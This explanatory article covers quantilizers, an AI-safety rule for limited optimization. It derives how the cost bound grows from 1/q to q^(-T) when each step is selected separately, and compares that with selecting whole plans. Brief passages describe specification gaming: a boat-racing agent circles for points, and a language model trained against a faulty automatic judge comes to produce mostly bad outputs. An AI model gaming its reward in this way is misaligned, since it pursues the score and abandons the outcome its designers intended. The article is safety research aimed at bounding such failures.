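# Quantilizing each action versus quantilizing whole plans, and how the cost bound grows with the number of steps

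## What a quantilizer is and why its cost is bounded by 1/q

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing among options when the score that ranks them leaves out something important. An agent that follows the rule starts from a distribution over options that its designers trust, such as what a competent person might do in the same position. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution and picks at random from that fraction, rather than taking the top-scoring option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the rule in 2015 and developed it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The rule's appeal is that it bounds the expected cost without any knowledge of what the score omits. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's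 work, an agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times.

That guarantee covers one choice. An agent that makes T choices in a row can apply the rule to each choice separately or once to its whole plan. Applying it to each choice can increase the factor in the bound from 1/q to (1/q)^T, which is ten billion when q = 0.1 and T = 10.

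### Why maximizing an incomplete score goes wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it got a high score but lost every race. On most routes points and progress go together, so a designer who compared points with progress on ordinary routes would have found nothing wrong with the score.

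The same thing happens in the training of language models, where developers often replace expensive human judgment with a cheap automatic judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a very small example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. One good output has true value 0, and every bad output has true value −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a positive score γ. The original language model produces a bad output with small probability ε, so the judge's mean squared error on that model's outputs is ε(1+γ)². For ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the error is only 0.004, and a reviewer who checked a hundred of the model's outputs at random would see no bad ones about nine times in ten. Training against the judge then reweights each output's probability by e^(β × score), where β measures the optimization pressure. With the same ε and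 γ, training at β = 10 raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to about 96%.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Under the conditions they set out, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. A quantilizer is one way to impose a limit, and it is unusual because its designer can state exactly how much protection it provides.

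### The definition

Let B(a) be the probability of option a under the **base distribution**, the trusted distribution that the quantilizer samples from. Let U(a) be the **ranking utility**, the imperfect score the agent uses to rank options. If an option's result is uncertain, U(a) is an expected score. The **cost** c(a) is the harm that the ranking utility leaves out. It is never negative, and nobody needs to know its value.

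A q-quantilizer sorts the options from best to worst by U and keeps those at the top of the list, stopping when their base probabilities add up to q. It then divides those probabilities by q so that they sum to 1. Each option a that it keeps gets probability B(a)/q, and every other option gets 0.

The cutoff usually falls in the middle of an option, or of a group of options with equal scores. Taylor's definition gives such a group whatever probability is left over and divides it in proportion to the base probabilities. If the options strictly above the cutoff have total base probability h, and the tied group has total base probability e, each tied option gets (B(a)/q)·(q − h)/e. Here is a case with q = 0.1, where h = 0.04 and e = 0.12:

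| Option | Ranking utility | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| x | 8 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5 |
| y | 8 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead orders tied options arbitrarily. The bound is the same under either convention, because no option's probability exceeds B(a)/q.

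The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of options. A million bizarre options that a person would almost never take have very little total probability in the base distribution, however well they score.

At q = 1 the agent keeps every option, so it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it selects the best-scoring option that the base distribution could produce. In the table, that option is w, and the agent always selects it when q is 0.04 or less.

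### The bound and its converse

Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probabilities. The proof of the bound needs only the fact that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every option a, and c(a) ≥ 0, so

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. This bound does not depend on the ranking utility, so it holds no matter how wrong that utility is.

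The converse also holds: an agent with probabilities P(a) satisfies the bound for all possible costs only if it respects the ceiling B(a)/q on every option. Suppose it makes some option d more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Let the cost be 1/B(d) on d and zero on everything else. The base distribution's expected cost is then B(d)·(1/B(d)) = 1, while the agent's is P(d)/B(d), which is more than 1/q. If the base distribution never chooses d and the agent sometimes does, no finite bound exists, because d could have any cost and the base distribution's expected cost would still be zero.

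It follows that an agent's **cost bound**, the largest factor by which its expected cost can exceed that of the base distribution, equals its largest **probability ratio** P(a)/B(a). For a quantilizer, this ratio is at most 1/q, but it can be smaller. For example, if the best-scoring option has base probability 0.3, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it, so the largest ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, rather than 10.

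The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects this to a family of standard measures of distance between distributions. One is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and an agent that maximizes its score minus a multiple of that distance is a quantilizer. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's own choices. Penalizing that average gives the exponential reweighting in the language-model example, which puts no fixed limit on the ratio for any one option. In the small model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked outputs by the faulty judge's scores would produce a bad output 1% of the time (ε/q), no matter how large γ was. The exponentially reweighted model produced one 96% of the time at β = 10, and the figure rises with γ.

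### A one-in-a-million disaster

MIRI's summary of the 2016 paper mentions an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution gives the probability that a human trader would adopt each trading plan, and a plan drawn from it has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a crash that costs everyone else $10 billion. The ranking utility is the fund's profit, which excludes that cost. The trader's expected cost to everyone else is $10,000 per plan.

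A 0.1-quantilizer causes the crash with probability at most one in 100,000, at an expected cost of at most $100,000. The actual figure depends on where the dangerous plans fall in the profit ranking. If they are all in the most profitable tenth, the quantilizer is ten times as likely as the trader to cause a crash. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, it is exactly as likely as the trader to cause one, and if they are all in the lower nine tenths, it never does. A maximizer has no such bound, because if the most profitable plan crashes the market, the maximizer adopts it every time, at a million times the trader's expected cost. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million could do the same.

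The calculation also answers an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that such an agent could reach a modest target by building a maximizer and handing it the task. If the trader would do that one time in a million, the 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000. MIRI argues, without numbers, that maximizing may be an effective way to meet a threshold but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

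The 1/q bound also limits how much more often a quantilizer can find good options. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by the methods a human uses. A base distribution trained to imitate human solving would almost never fill in the grid correctly. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer succeeds at most once in a hundred million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization for roughly this reason. Such limits restrict the agent's planning and execution uniformly, and the paper does not expect them to be worth the loss in performance. The loss depends on the task. If competent people already find an excellent option one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks those options at the top finds one every time.

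### Why no other rule scores higher under the same bound

Suppose a designer requires that expected cost grow by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the cost function is. By the converse, the agent's distribution must then satisfy P(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every option a. The quantilizer gets the most expected ranking utility under these ceilings by giving the best option as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other permitted distribution, unless it differs only in how it divides probability among ties, puts some probability on a worse option while a better one is still below its ceiling. Moving a little of that probability to the better option raises the expected ranking utility without breaking the constraint.

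The argument does not determine which q to use. Suppose the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, and measures cost in the same units as utility. Then a q-quantilizer guarantees an expected result of at least E_Q[U] − k/q, where E_Q[U] is its expected ranking utility. If the base distribution's ranking utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90, compared with 0.495 for pure imitation (q = 1) and about −4 for q = 0.001. If k is 0.5 or more, pure imitation gives the best guarantee.

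### What the guarantee needs

The base distribution must have a low expected cost, because a 0.1-quantilizer can multiply that cost by as much as ten. If the trader would crash the market one time in twenty, the quantilizer may crash it one time in two. According to MIRI's summary, a lot depends on how the designers specify the base distribution, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary options tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Ordinary options might be like this if everyday actions have large remote consequences that a very capable agent could predict. For a person who cannot tell the harmful actions from the beneficial ones, the harms and benefits would roughly cancel, so the person would look safe on average. But the cost counts only the harms, so the base distribution's expected cost would be large, and the quantilizer could multiply it without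 preserving the benefits that offset it.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the distribution Q, but Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only a sample of demonstrations to learn from and only approximates Q. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The other requirement is that the cost is never negative. The proof multiplies Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q by c(a), which flips the inequality if c(a) is below zero. A negative cost means that the ranking utility has left out a benefit. For example, a trader's habit of double-checking orders might lower profit a little but do a lot of unmeasured good, and a quantilizer that ranks by profit would tend to discard it.

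Carey works out what happens then. True performance is the ranking utility plus an omitted term I(a), which can be a harm or a benefit, and the only thing known about the base distribution is that its average omitted term is no worse than −k. The best available guarantee depends on how far the omitted term can go in each direction (here b is a positive limit, and E_B is the average under the base distribution):

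| Omitted term | Best guaranteed performance | Rule that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most b, harm unlimited | E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q | A quantilizer, for a suitable q |
| Harm at most b, benefit unlimited | The larger of max U − b and E_B[U] − k | Maximizing or imitating |
| Unlimited in both directions | E_B[U] − k | Imitating |

With b = 0, the top row is Taylor's original result. For larger b, the bound comes from applying the 1/q result to the cost b − I(a), which is never negative and averages at most k + b under the base distribution, and then subtracting b. The extra term can be large. It is 9 when q = 0.1, b = 1 and k = 0. This worst case occurs when actions in the lower nine tenths of the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 1 and those in the top tenth have a hidden harm of 9. The base distribution looks harmless because its average is zero, but the quantilizer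 samples only from the harmful top tenth.

When harms are bounded but benefits are not, compromising between imitation and maximization stops being useful. Carey's proof splits any strategy into a share of pure imitation and a remainder, assigns the maximum harm to every option in the remainder, and places a compensating benefit on the options that the strategy makes less likely than imitation would. The strategy's guarantee is then a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and one no better than the maximizer's, so a designer does at least as well by choosing one of the two outright.

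When neither the omitted harm nor the omitted benefit has a limit, the guarantee fails for any strategy that differs from the base distribution. Such a strategy must take some option more often and another less often. If the first option has a huge omitted harm and the second a huge omitted benefit, sized to cancel under the base distribution, the strategy's expected performance can be arbitrarily bad. Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilization gives useful guarantees only when the omitted benefit has an upper limit. That assumption seems reasonable for a narrow task, where a person's unrecorded good habits can do only limited good, but doubtful for an agent with open-ended influence on the world.

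### Steps, policies and the meaning of "option"

So far an option has been anything the agent can choose once, but describing an agent that acts over time takes a few more terms. In each **step**, the agent observes its situation and then acts. The **horizon** T is the number of steps at which it makes a choice. A **plan** is a list of T actions fixed in advance. A **policy** is a rule, possibly random, that picks the next action based on everything the agent has observed so far, which is also how Everitt and colleagues define an agent. A **trajectory** is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. Its probability is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the policy picks that action given the history and the probability that the environment responds with that observation.

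The definition of a quantilizer fits single actions, plans and policies equally well. In its summary, MIRI describes quantilizers as selecting actions, and warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Carey, who applies the idea to video games and simulated robots, states that in multi-step problems the "actions" of the theory must be understood as policies. A trader who works 250 days a year could draw one trade each morning from the top tenth of that day's possible trades, or draw one strategy for the whole year from the top tenth of strategies. In both cases, the 1/q bound applies to the harm done by whatever is selected. But if a crash can only be caused by a particular sequence of trades over many days, the bound for a single trade does not show how the crash's probability changes when the agent makes 250 separate selections.

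## How the bound becomes q to the power minus T when every step is selected

Suppose a market crash requires two particular trades, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, and a human trader would make each of them one time in ten, independently. The human causes the crash one time in a hundred. Now suppose an agent instead draws each morning's trade from the most profitable tenth of that morning's options, and on both days the dangerous trade is the only one in that tenth. The agent is certain to make both trades. Each trade is ten times as likely as it was for the human, so the pair is a hundred times as likely.

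**Per-step quantilization** takes the top fraction q afresh at every step. Its cost bound comes from multiplying the steps' ratios over a whole run.

### The derivation

Let h_t be the history when the agent chooses its action at step t: every earlier observation and action, plus the observation that opens the step. The base policy takes action a_t with probability B(a_t | h_t), and the per-step quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a_t | h_t). The environment produces observation o_t with probability E(o_t | past), where the past is everything that happened before it. A trajectory τ then has these two probabilities:

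P_B(τ) = E(o_1) · B(a_1 | h_1) · E(o_2 | past) · B(a_2 | h_2) · … · E(o_T | past) · B(a_T | h_T)

P_Q(τ) = E(o_1) · Q(a_1 | h_1) · E(o_2 | past) · Q(a_2 | h_2) · … · E(o_T | past) · Q(a_T | h_T)

The environment's terms are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we divide:

P_Q(τ) / P_B(τ) = Π Q(a_t | h_t) / B(a_t | h_t) ≤ (1/q)^T = q^(−T).

Each of the T ratios is at most 1/q, for the same reason as in a single choice, so their product is at most q^(−T). Multiplying by a cost c(τ) ≥ 0 and summing over trajectories shows that the agent's expected cost is at most q^(−T) times that of the base policy.

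As with a single choice, the bound holds for any ranking utility, even one that changes from day to day. If the fraction changes between days, the bound becomes (1/q_1) · (1/q_2) · … · (1/q_T).

The derivation relies on two assumptions. One is that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to how the agent chooses them. If a rival firm can read the agent's program, it may treat the agent differently from a human who has made identical trades. If it does, the environment's terms differ between the two and no longer cancel.

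The other assumption is that B(a | h) describes the same trusted policy after every history, including histories that the trusted policy almost never produces. After five selections at q = 0.1, the agent may hold a position that a human trader would reach one time in 100,000, so there may be no record of what people do from there. If the designers fill the gap with a learned model of human behavior, the theorem compares the agent with that model rather than with a human.

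Reinforcement learning researchers use the same product of ratios to estimate, from recorded runs of an old policy, how well a new one would do. They weight each run by its product. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) states that the variance of these weights may grow exponentially with the horizon (the number of steps), which is called the "curse of horizon". In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64 steps, so it grows by a factor of about 1.43 per step.

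If a per-step quantilizer's top fraction has base probability exactly q at every step, then under the base policy the product of the per-step probability ratios equals q^(−T) with probability q^T and is zero otherwise. Its mean is therefore 1 and its variance is q^(−T) − 1. Even a mild q of 0.7 makes the variance grow at the rate in the survey's example. This variance also limits what designers can learn before they deploy the agent. If they use records of human runs to predict how a 0.1-quantilizer will behave over six steps, only about one record in a million shows a run that the agent could produce.

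### Costs that reach the bound

Let S be the set of trajectories in which every action came from the top fraction at its step. Assume again that the top fraction has base probability exactly q at every step, so that the cutoff never splits an action. The base policy then produces a trajectory in S with probability q^T, and the agent always produces one. If trajectories in S have cost 1 and all others have cost 0, the expected cost is q^T under the base policy and 1 under the agent, which is larger by a factor of exactly q^(−T).

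How the cost is spread within S makes no difference. Every trajectory in S is q^(−T) times as likely as before, so any cost that is zero outside S reaches the bound. This gives an exact formula for other costs as well:

actual factor = q^(−T) × (the share of the base policy's expected cost that falls on S).

With q = 0.1 and T = 3, the bound is 1,000, and S contains one in a thousand of the base policy's runs. If those runs account for a thousandth of the expected cost, the factor is 1 and selection doesn't raise the expected cost. If they account for a tenth of it, the factor is 100. The agent never incurs a cost that falls only on runs with exactly two top-tenth actions out of three, because all three of its actions are in the top tenth. The bound is high because it has to cover the case in which the top-ranked actions at every step are harmful in combination.

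### Taylor's two-number game

Taylor compares the two ways of selecting in a simple game. The player picks two numbers between 0 and 1, and the ranking utility is their sum. Under the base distribution, the two numbers are independent and uniform, so the pair (x, y) is uniformly distributed over the unit square. The fraction q is 1/8.

If the agent selects each number separately, it draws each one uniformly from the top eighth, 0.875 to 1. The pair then lies in a square in the top corner with sides of 1/8 and an area of 1/64, so the agent makes each pair in it 64 times as likely as the base distribution does.

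If the agent selects the pair as a whole, it keeps the 1/8 of pairs with the largest sums. For s between 1 and 2, the pairs whose sum is at least s form a triangle of area (2 − s)²/2, which equals 1/8 when s = 1.5. The agent draws uniformly from this triangle, so each pair in it becomes 8 times as likely. The small square lies inside the triangle because the smallest sum in the square is 1.75.

Which method has the higher expected cost depends on which pairs are harmful. In the table below, the pairs described in the first column have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0. The last two columns give the factor by which each method multiplies the expected cost.

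| Pairs that carry the cost | Base probability | Each number selected separately | Pair selected as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers at least 0.875 | 1/64 | 64 | 8 |
| Sum at least 1.5 | 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum at least 1.5, but one or both numbers below 0.875 | 7/64 | 0 | 8 |
| First number at least 0.875 | 1/8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| All pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 64 arises because Taylor's cost falls only on the small square. A draw from the base distribution lands there one time in 64. Separate selection lands there every time, which multiplies the expected cost by 64. Selection of the whole pair lands there one time in eight, which multiplies it by 8. Any cost confined to the small square gives the same two factors.

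The third row reverses the order. Separate selection never produces a lopsided pair such as (0.99, 0.6), so a harm that comes only from lopsided pairs never occurs, while selection of the whole pair multiplies that harm by 8. Selecting the whole pair has the lower worst case, but not the lower cost in every case. In the fourth row, the harm depends on one number alone, and separate selection multiplies it by only 8, which is why costs that add up across steps are much easier to bound.

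### Steps that leave little choice

In many settings the factor q^(−T) is far larger than anything the agent can cause. Text generation is an extreme example. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common method called top-π sampling cuts the least likely tokens at each position, keeping the smallest set whose total probability reaches π, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In effect, this selects at each step by ranking tokens by their probability.

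Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compare rescaling at every token with rescaling once over whole strings. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions can grow in proportion to the maximum length T but never exceeds T · log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability that the method keeps at any position. This limit is the logarithm of the per-step cost bound, with p_min in place of q. They call values of π between 0.8 and 0.95 typical, and their experiments generate up to 512 tokens. At π = 0.9, the bound over 512 tokens is (1/0.9)^512, or about 3 × 10^23.

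The number is that large only if the method removes a full tenth of the probability at every token, and it often removes much less. If one token has probability 0.99, the method keeps only that token, and the ratio is 1/0.99 instead of 1/0.9.

The same limit applies to any quantilizer: as with a single choice, an action whose base probability p is above q becomes at most 1/p times as likely. For a trajectory whose actions have base probabilities p_1, …, p_T, the ratio is therefore at most

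min(1/q, 1/p_1) · min(1/q, 1/p_2) · … · min(1/q, 1/p_T).

A forced step, where p = 1, contributes a factor of 1 and drops out.

Best-of-n sampling, a close relative of quantilization, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula for its output probabilities in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) implies that no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the original model, so the method has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The increase can be much smaller. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so that output never becomes more than twice as likely, even with n = 1,000. Researchers had been using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, but Beirami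 and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. The formula grows without limit as n increases, while the true divergence in this example never exceeds log 2.

Suppose the only route to a disaster takes ten steps. Six are forced, two are choices that the base policy makes half the time, and the last two need actions with base probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02. The base policy follows the route with probability 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.00025, or one time in 4,000. For q = 0.1, the general bound is 10^10. The sharper bound is 2 · 2 · 10 · 10 = 400, so the agent follows the route at most one time in ten. The effective horizon is the number of steps on the route that leave a real choice, which here is closer to three than to ten.

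A run can be unsafe even if the factor at each step is small. A dangerous route of twenty choices, each with base probability 0.5, has a base probability of about one in a million. If the ranking utility prefers the dangerous branch every time, a 0.1-quantilizer takes that route with certainty, even though no step's probability more than doubles.

Suppose a step is nearly forced, with one action at base probability 0.999 and another at 0.001. If the rare action ranks lower, a 0.1-quantilizer never takes it. If it ranks higher, its probability rises tenfold to 0.01. Over 500 steps where it ranks higher, the chance of at least one rare action goes from 39% to over 99%. Nearly forced steps add little to the ratio of a run that always takes the common action, but each higher-ranked rare action a run takes multiplies its ratio by ten.

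Many of a language model's steps are nearly forced. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that about half of the tokens in models' written reasoning have an entropy below 0.01. With natural logarithms, this means the likeliest token has a probability of at least 0.99. Only 20% of tokens have an entropy above 0.672, which is about that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Similarly, *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

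The number of choices that change the course of the reasoning seems to be smaller still. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the top 30% of tokens by entropy as high-entropy and finds that fewer than a tenth of those serve to plan the reasoning. Most of the others vary only the phrasing or the details of a calculation. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that leaves fewer than 30 high-entropy planning tokens. At q = 0.1, this would reduce the bound from 10^1000 to below 10^30, which is still useless as a guarantee.

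Entropy is also an unreliable way to count real choices. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) points out that entropy mixes choices of wording with choices of content, and gives a constructed example with two positions in a text. At the first position, the wording is open but the content is almost settled, while at the second, the content could go several ways. The first position has higher entropy, although its uncertainty about content is 16 times smaller.

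For a harm that depends only on content, choices of wording should not count toward the effective horizon. If the ranking utility is higher for one of two synonyms, the sentence using it becomes more likely and the other less likely, but their combined probability stays the same. The bound still counts such a step in full because it must also cover harms that depend on exact wording.

### What counts as a step

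T is the number of times the agent selects, which may differ from the number of actions it takes. An agent that writes ten drafts of a message and sends the best one selects once, however long the message is. If it instead picks the best of ten candidates for every word, it selects hundreds of times. The designer decides how to divide the behavior into steps, and the bound depends heavily on that decision.

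As an illustration, take an assistant that handles 10 tasks a day, with 20 messages per task and 200 words per message, and let q be 0.1 at every selection:

| The agent selects | Selections per day | Cost bound for the day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole day's work at once | 1 | 10 |
| Each task | 10 | 10^10 |
| Each message | 200 | 10^200 |
| Each word | 40,000 | 10^40,000 |

The term "0.1-quantilizer" therefore doesn't fully describe an agent that acts over time. It fits all four rows, but the usual factor of ten applies to the whole day only in the first.

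Developers already select at several of these levels. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n can select whole outputs or smaller blocks, and that selecting block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates. In the worst case, however, best-of-100 over a whole response has a cost bound of 100, while best-of-10 in each of ten blocks has a bound of 10^10.

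*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an upper bound on the divergence from the original model for a method that selects among candidate blocks of 16 tokens. The bound is 2.9 with two candidates per block, 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen, and it rises when the blocks get shorter. Each of these figures is about 15 times log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates, as expected for a response of about 15 blocks. Fifteen separate best-of-16 selections have a cost bound of 16^15, or about 10^18.

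### How fast the bound grows, and when it says nothing

The table gives q^(−T) for several fractions and horizons, with every step counted as a real choice.

| q | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 | T = 30 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 2.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.87 | 23.6 | 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10^10 | 10^30 | 10^100 |
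| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^20 | 10^60 | 10^200 |

Most of the larger entries have no practical meaning, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability p0 over the whole run. The theorem limits the agent's probability to p0 · q^(−T), and once that product reaches 1 the limit excludes nothing. This happens when T · ln(1/q) ≥ ln(1/p0), or

T ≥ ln(1/p0) / ln(1/q).

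For a one-in-a-million disaster and q = 0.1, the horizon is 6. After five selections the theorem still guarantees that the agent causes the disaster at most one time in ten, and after six it guarantees nothing. For a one-in-a-billion disaster and q = 0.5, the horizon is 30. Rounded up to whole steps, other cases look like this:

| q | p0 = one in a thousand | p0 = one in a million | p0 = one in a billion |
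|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 132 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Making the base policy safer helps little, because p0 enters the formula only through its logarithm. If the designers make a disaster a thousand times rarer, they gain three steps at q = 0.1 and ten at q = 0.5.

The same formula works for costs in money if p0 is the base policy's expected cost divided by the largest possible cost. For the stock trader who might set off a $10 billion crash, that ratio is one in a million. If a 0.1-quantilizer selected each day's trades separately, then after six days the theorem would no longer rule out a guaranteed crash.

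p0 refers to the entire run, so if the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash on each day, p0 for a year of 250 trading days is about one in 4,000. With q = 0.9, the bound exceeds 1 after 79 selections and no longer limits the probability of a crash. With q = 0.99, the factor over all 250 days is 12.3, which limits that probability to about 0.3%.

Beyond this horizon, the bound no longer guarantees that a disaster is unlikely, but that does not make one likely. The bound does not establish how close a real ranking utility comes to the worst case.

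### Choosing the fraction from the total

A designer can also start from the total factor F that seems acceptable over the whole run and work out the fraction for each step. Setting q^(−T) = F gives

q = F^(−1/T).

To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, q must be 10^(−0.01), or about 0.977, so the agent may discard only the worst 2.3% of the base distribution at each step. For the same total, q is 0.794 for 10 steps, 0.991 for 250 and 0.998 for 1,000. For long runs with a total factor of F, the agent can discard roughly ln(F)/T of the distribution at each step, so doubling the number of steps halves that share. In Taylor's game, selecting each number separately would require q = 0.354 for each, instead of 0.125, to keep the total factor at 8.

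At q = 0.977, the agent behaves almost like the base policy with its worst actions filtered out. This changes little if the designer accepts a larger cost bound. A factor of 1,000 over 100 steps allows q = 0.933, which still keeps more than nine tenths of the base distribution at every step.

The guarantee still holds if the fraction q_t varies between steps, as long as the product of the factors 1/q_t is at most F. With F = 10 and 100 steps, the agent could sample from the top tenth of actions on one step, or from the top 32% on two steps, and imitate the base policy on the rest. This suits a task in which most steps are routine and a few matter much more. The agent can choose those few steps during the run, provided that the product stays at or below 10 on every trajectory it could follow.

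## Choosing once among whole plans, and when a step-by-step rule does the same

A designer can limit the total factor to 10 without dividing it among the steps. In **whole-plan quantilization**, the agent draws once from the top fraction q of complete plans or policies and then carries out the one it drew. The whole plan counts as a single option, so the single-choice proof applies unchanged and the cost bound is 1/q for any number of steps. The agent that chose each morning's trade separately was certain to cause the two-day market crash, but a 0.1-quantilizer over two-day plans causes it with probability at most 1/10.

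This leaves open what exactly the agent draws, and whether it has to settle everything on Monday morning.

### Plans, policies and trajectories

The simplest thing to draw is a plan, such as "buy on Monday, sell on Tuesday". The agent ranks plans by their expected utility over everything the market might do, draws one from the top fraction and follows it whatever happens. This works if the environment is predictable, but a trader who ignores Monday's news on Tuesday will do badly.

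A policy can react to news, but choosing among policies requires a base distribution over complete policies, and designers usually have a single random policy B(a | h). They can convert it by drawing an action from B(a | h) in advance for every history h that could arise and recording the actions in a table. Following a random table produces each trajectory with the same probability as acting from the base policy step by step. The agent ranks the tables by expected utility and draws one from the top fraction q, which makes each table at most 1/q times as likely as before. A trajectory's probability is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the tables that could produce it, so it also rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

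The agent's behavior depends on how the designers divide the base distribution into policies. If they treat the base policy as a single option with probability 1, the quantilizer returns it unchanged for any q. If they have records of a hundred traders and treat each trader's habits as one policy, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the ten best traders at random and imitates that person all year. If the policies are tables of decisions instead, the quantilizer can also combine good decisions that no single trader would make together. The bound is 1/q in each case.

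The agent could also try to draw a trajectory. In a deterministic environment, a plan fixes the trajectory, so choosing one is the same as choosing the other. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, sets a threshold for the return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, and samples from the base distribution over trajectories, restricted to those that reach the threshold. The fraction q is then the base probability of reaching it. Kolb chose trajectories because it seemed infeasible to break down a ranking of policies by expected utility into separate choices of action. With five choices between two actions, and one of two observations between each choice and the next, there are 32 plans and 512 trajectories, but about 2.1 billion tables.

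### Why ranking trajectories selects for luck

When the environment involves chance, a good outcome may come from a good decision or from luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $10 and pays $30 one time in five. A buyer ends up $20 ahead or $10 behind, and loses $4 on average. Under the base distribution, the agent buys a ticket half the time and otherwise keeps the money, so 10% of runs gain $20, 50% break even and 40% lose $10.

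The top tenth of these trajectories are the winning ones, and all of them start with buying a ticket. An agent that copies the actions in the top tenth therefore always buys, but it can't copy the winning numbers. It loses $4 on average, compared with $2 for the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the two actions by expected utility always keeps the money.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the same failure in agents that learn from recorded runs. A model learns to predict which action preceded a given return, and the user then asks for a high return. In the paper's gambling example, the records contain three actions equally often. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. When the user asks for a return of 1, a third of the matching records come from a gamble that averages −2.5. An agent that imitates those records averages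 −0.17, and more data doesn't help.

That paper addresses this by sorting trajectories into groups whose labels carry no information about chance outcomes, and conditioning on each group's average return. That average estimates the expected utility of a way of behaving. The table gives each method's best performance, on a scale where the highest possible expected return is 1.

| Task | Conditioning on a run's own return | Conditioning on a group's average return |
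|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

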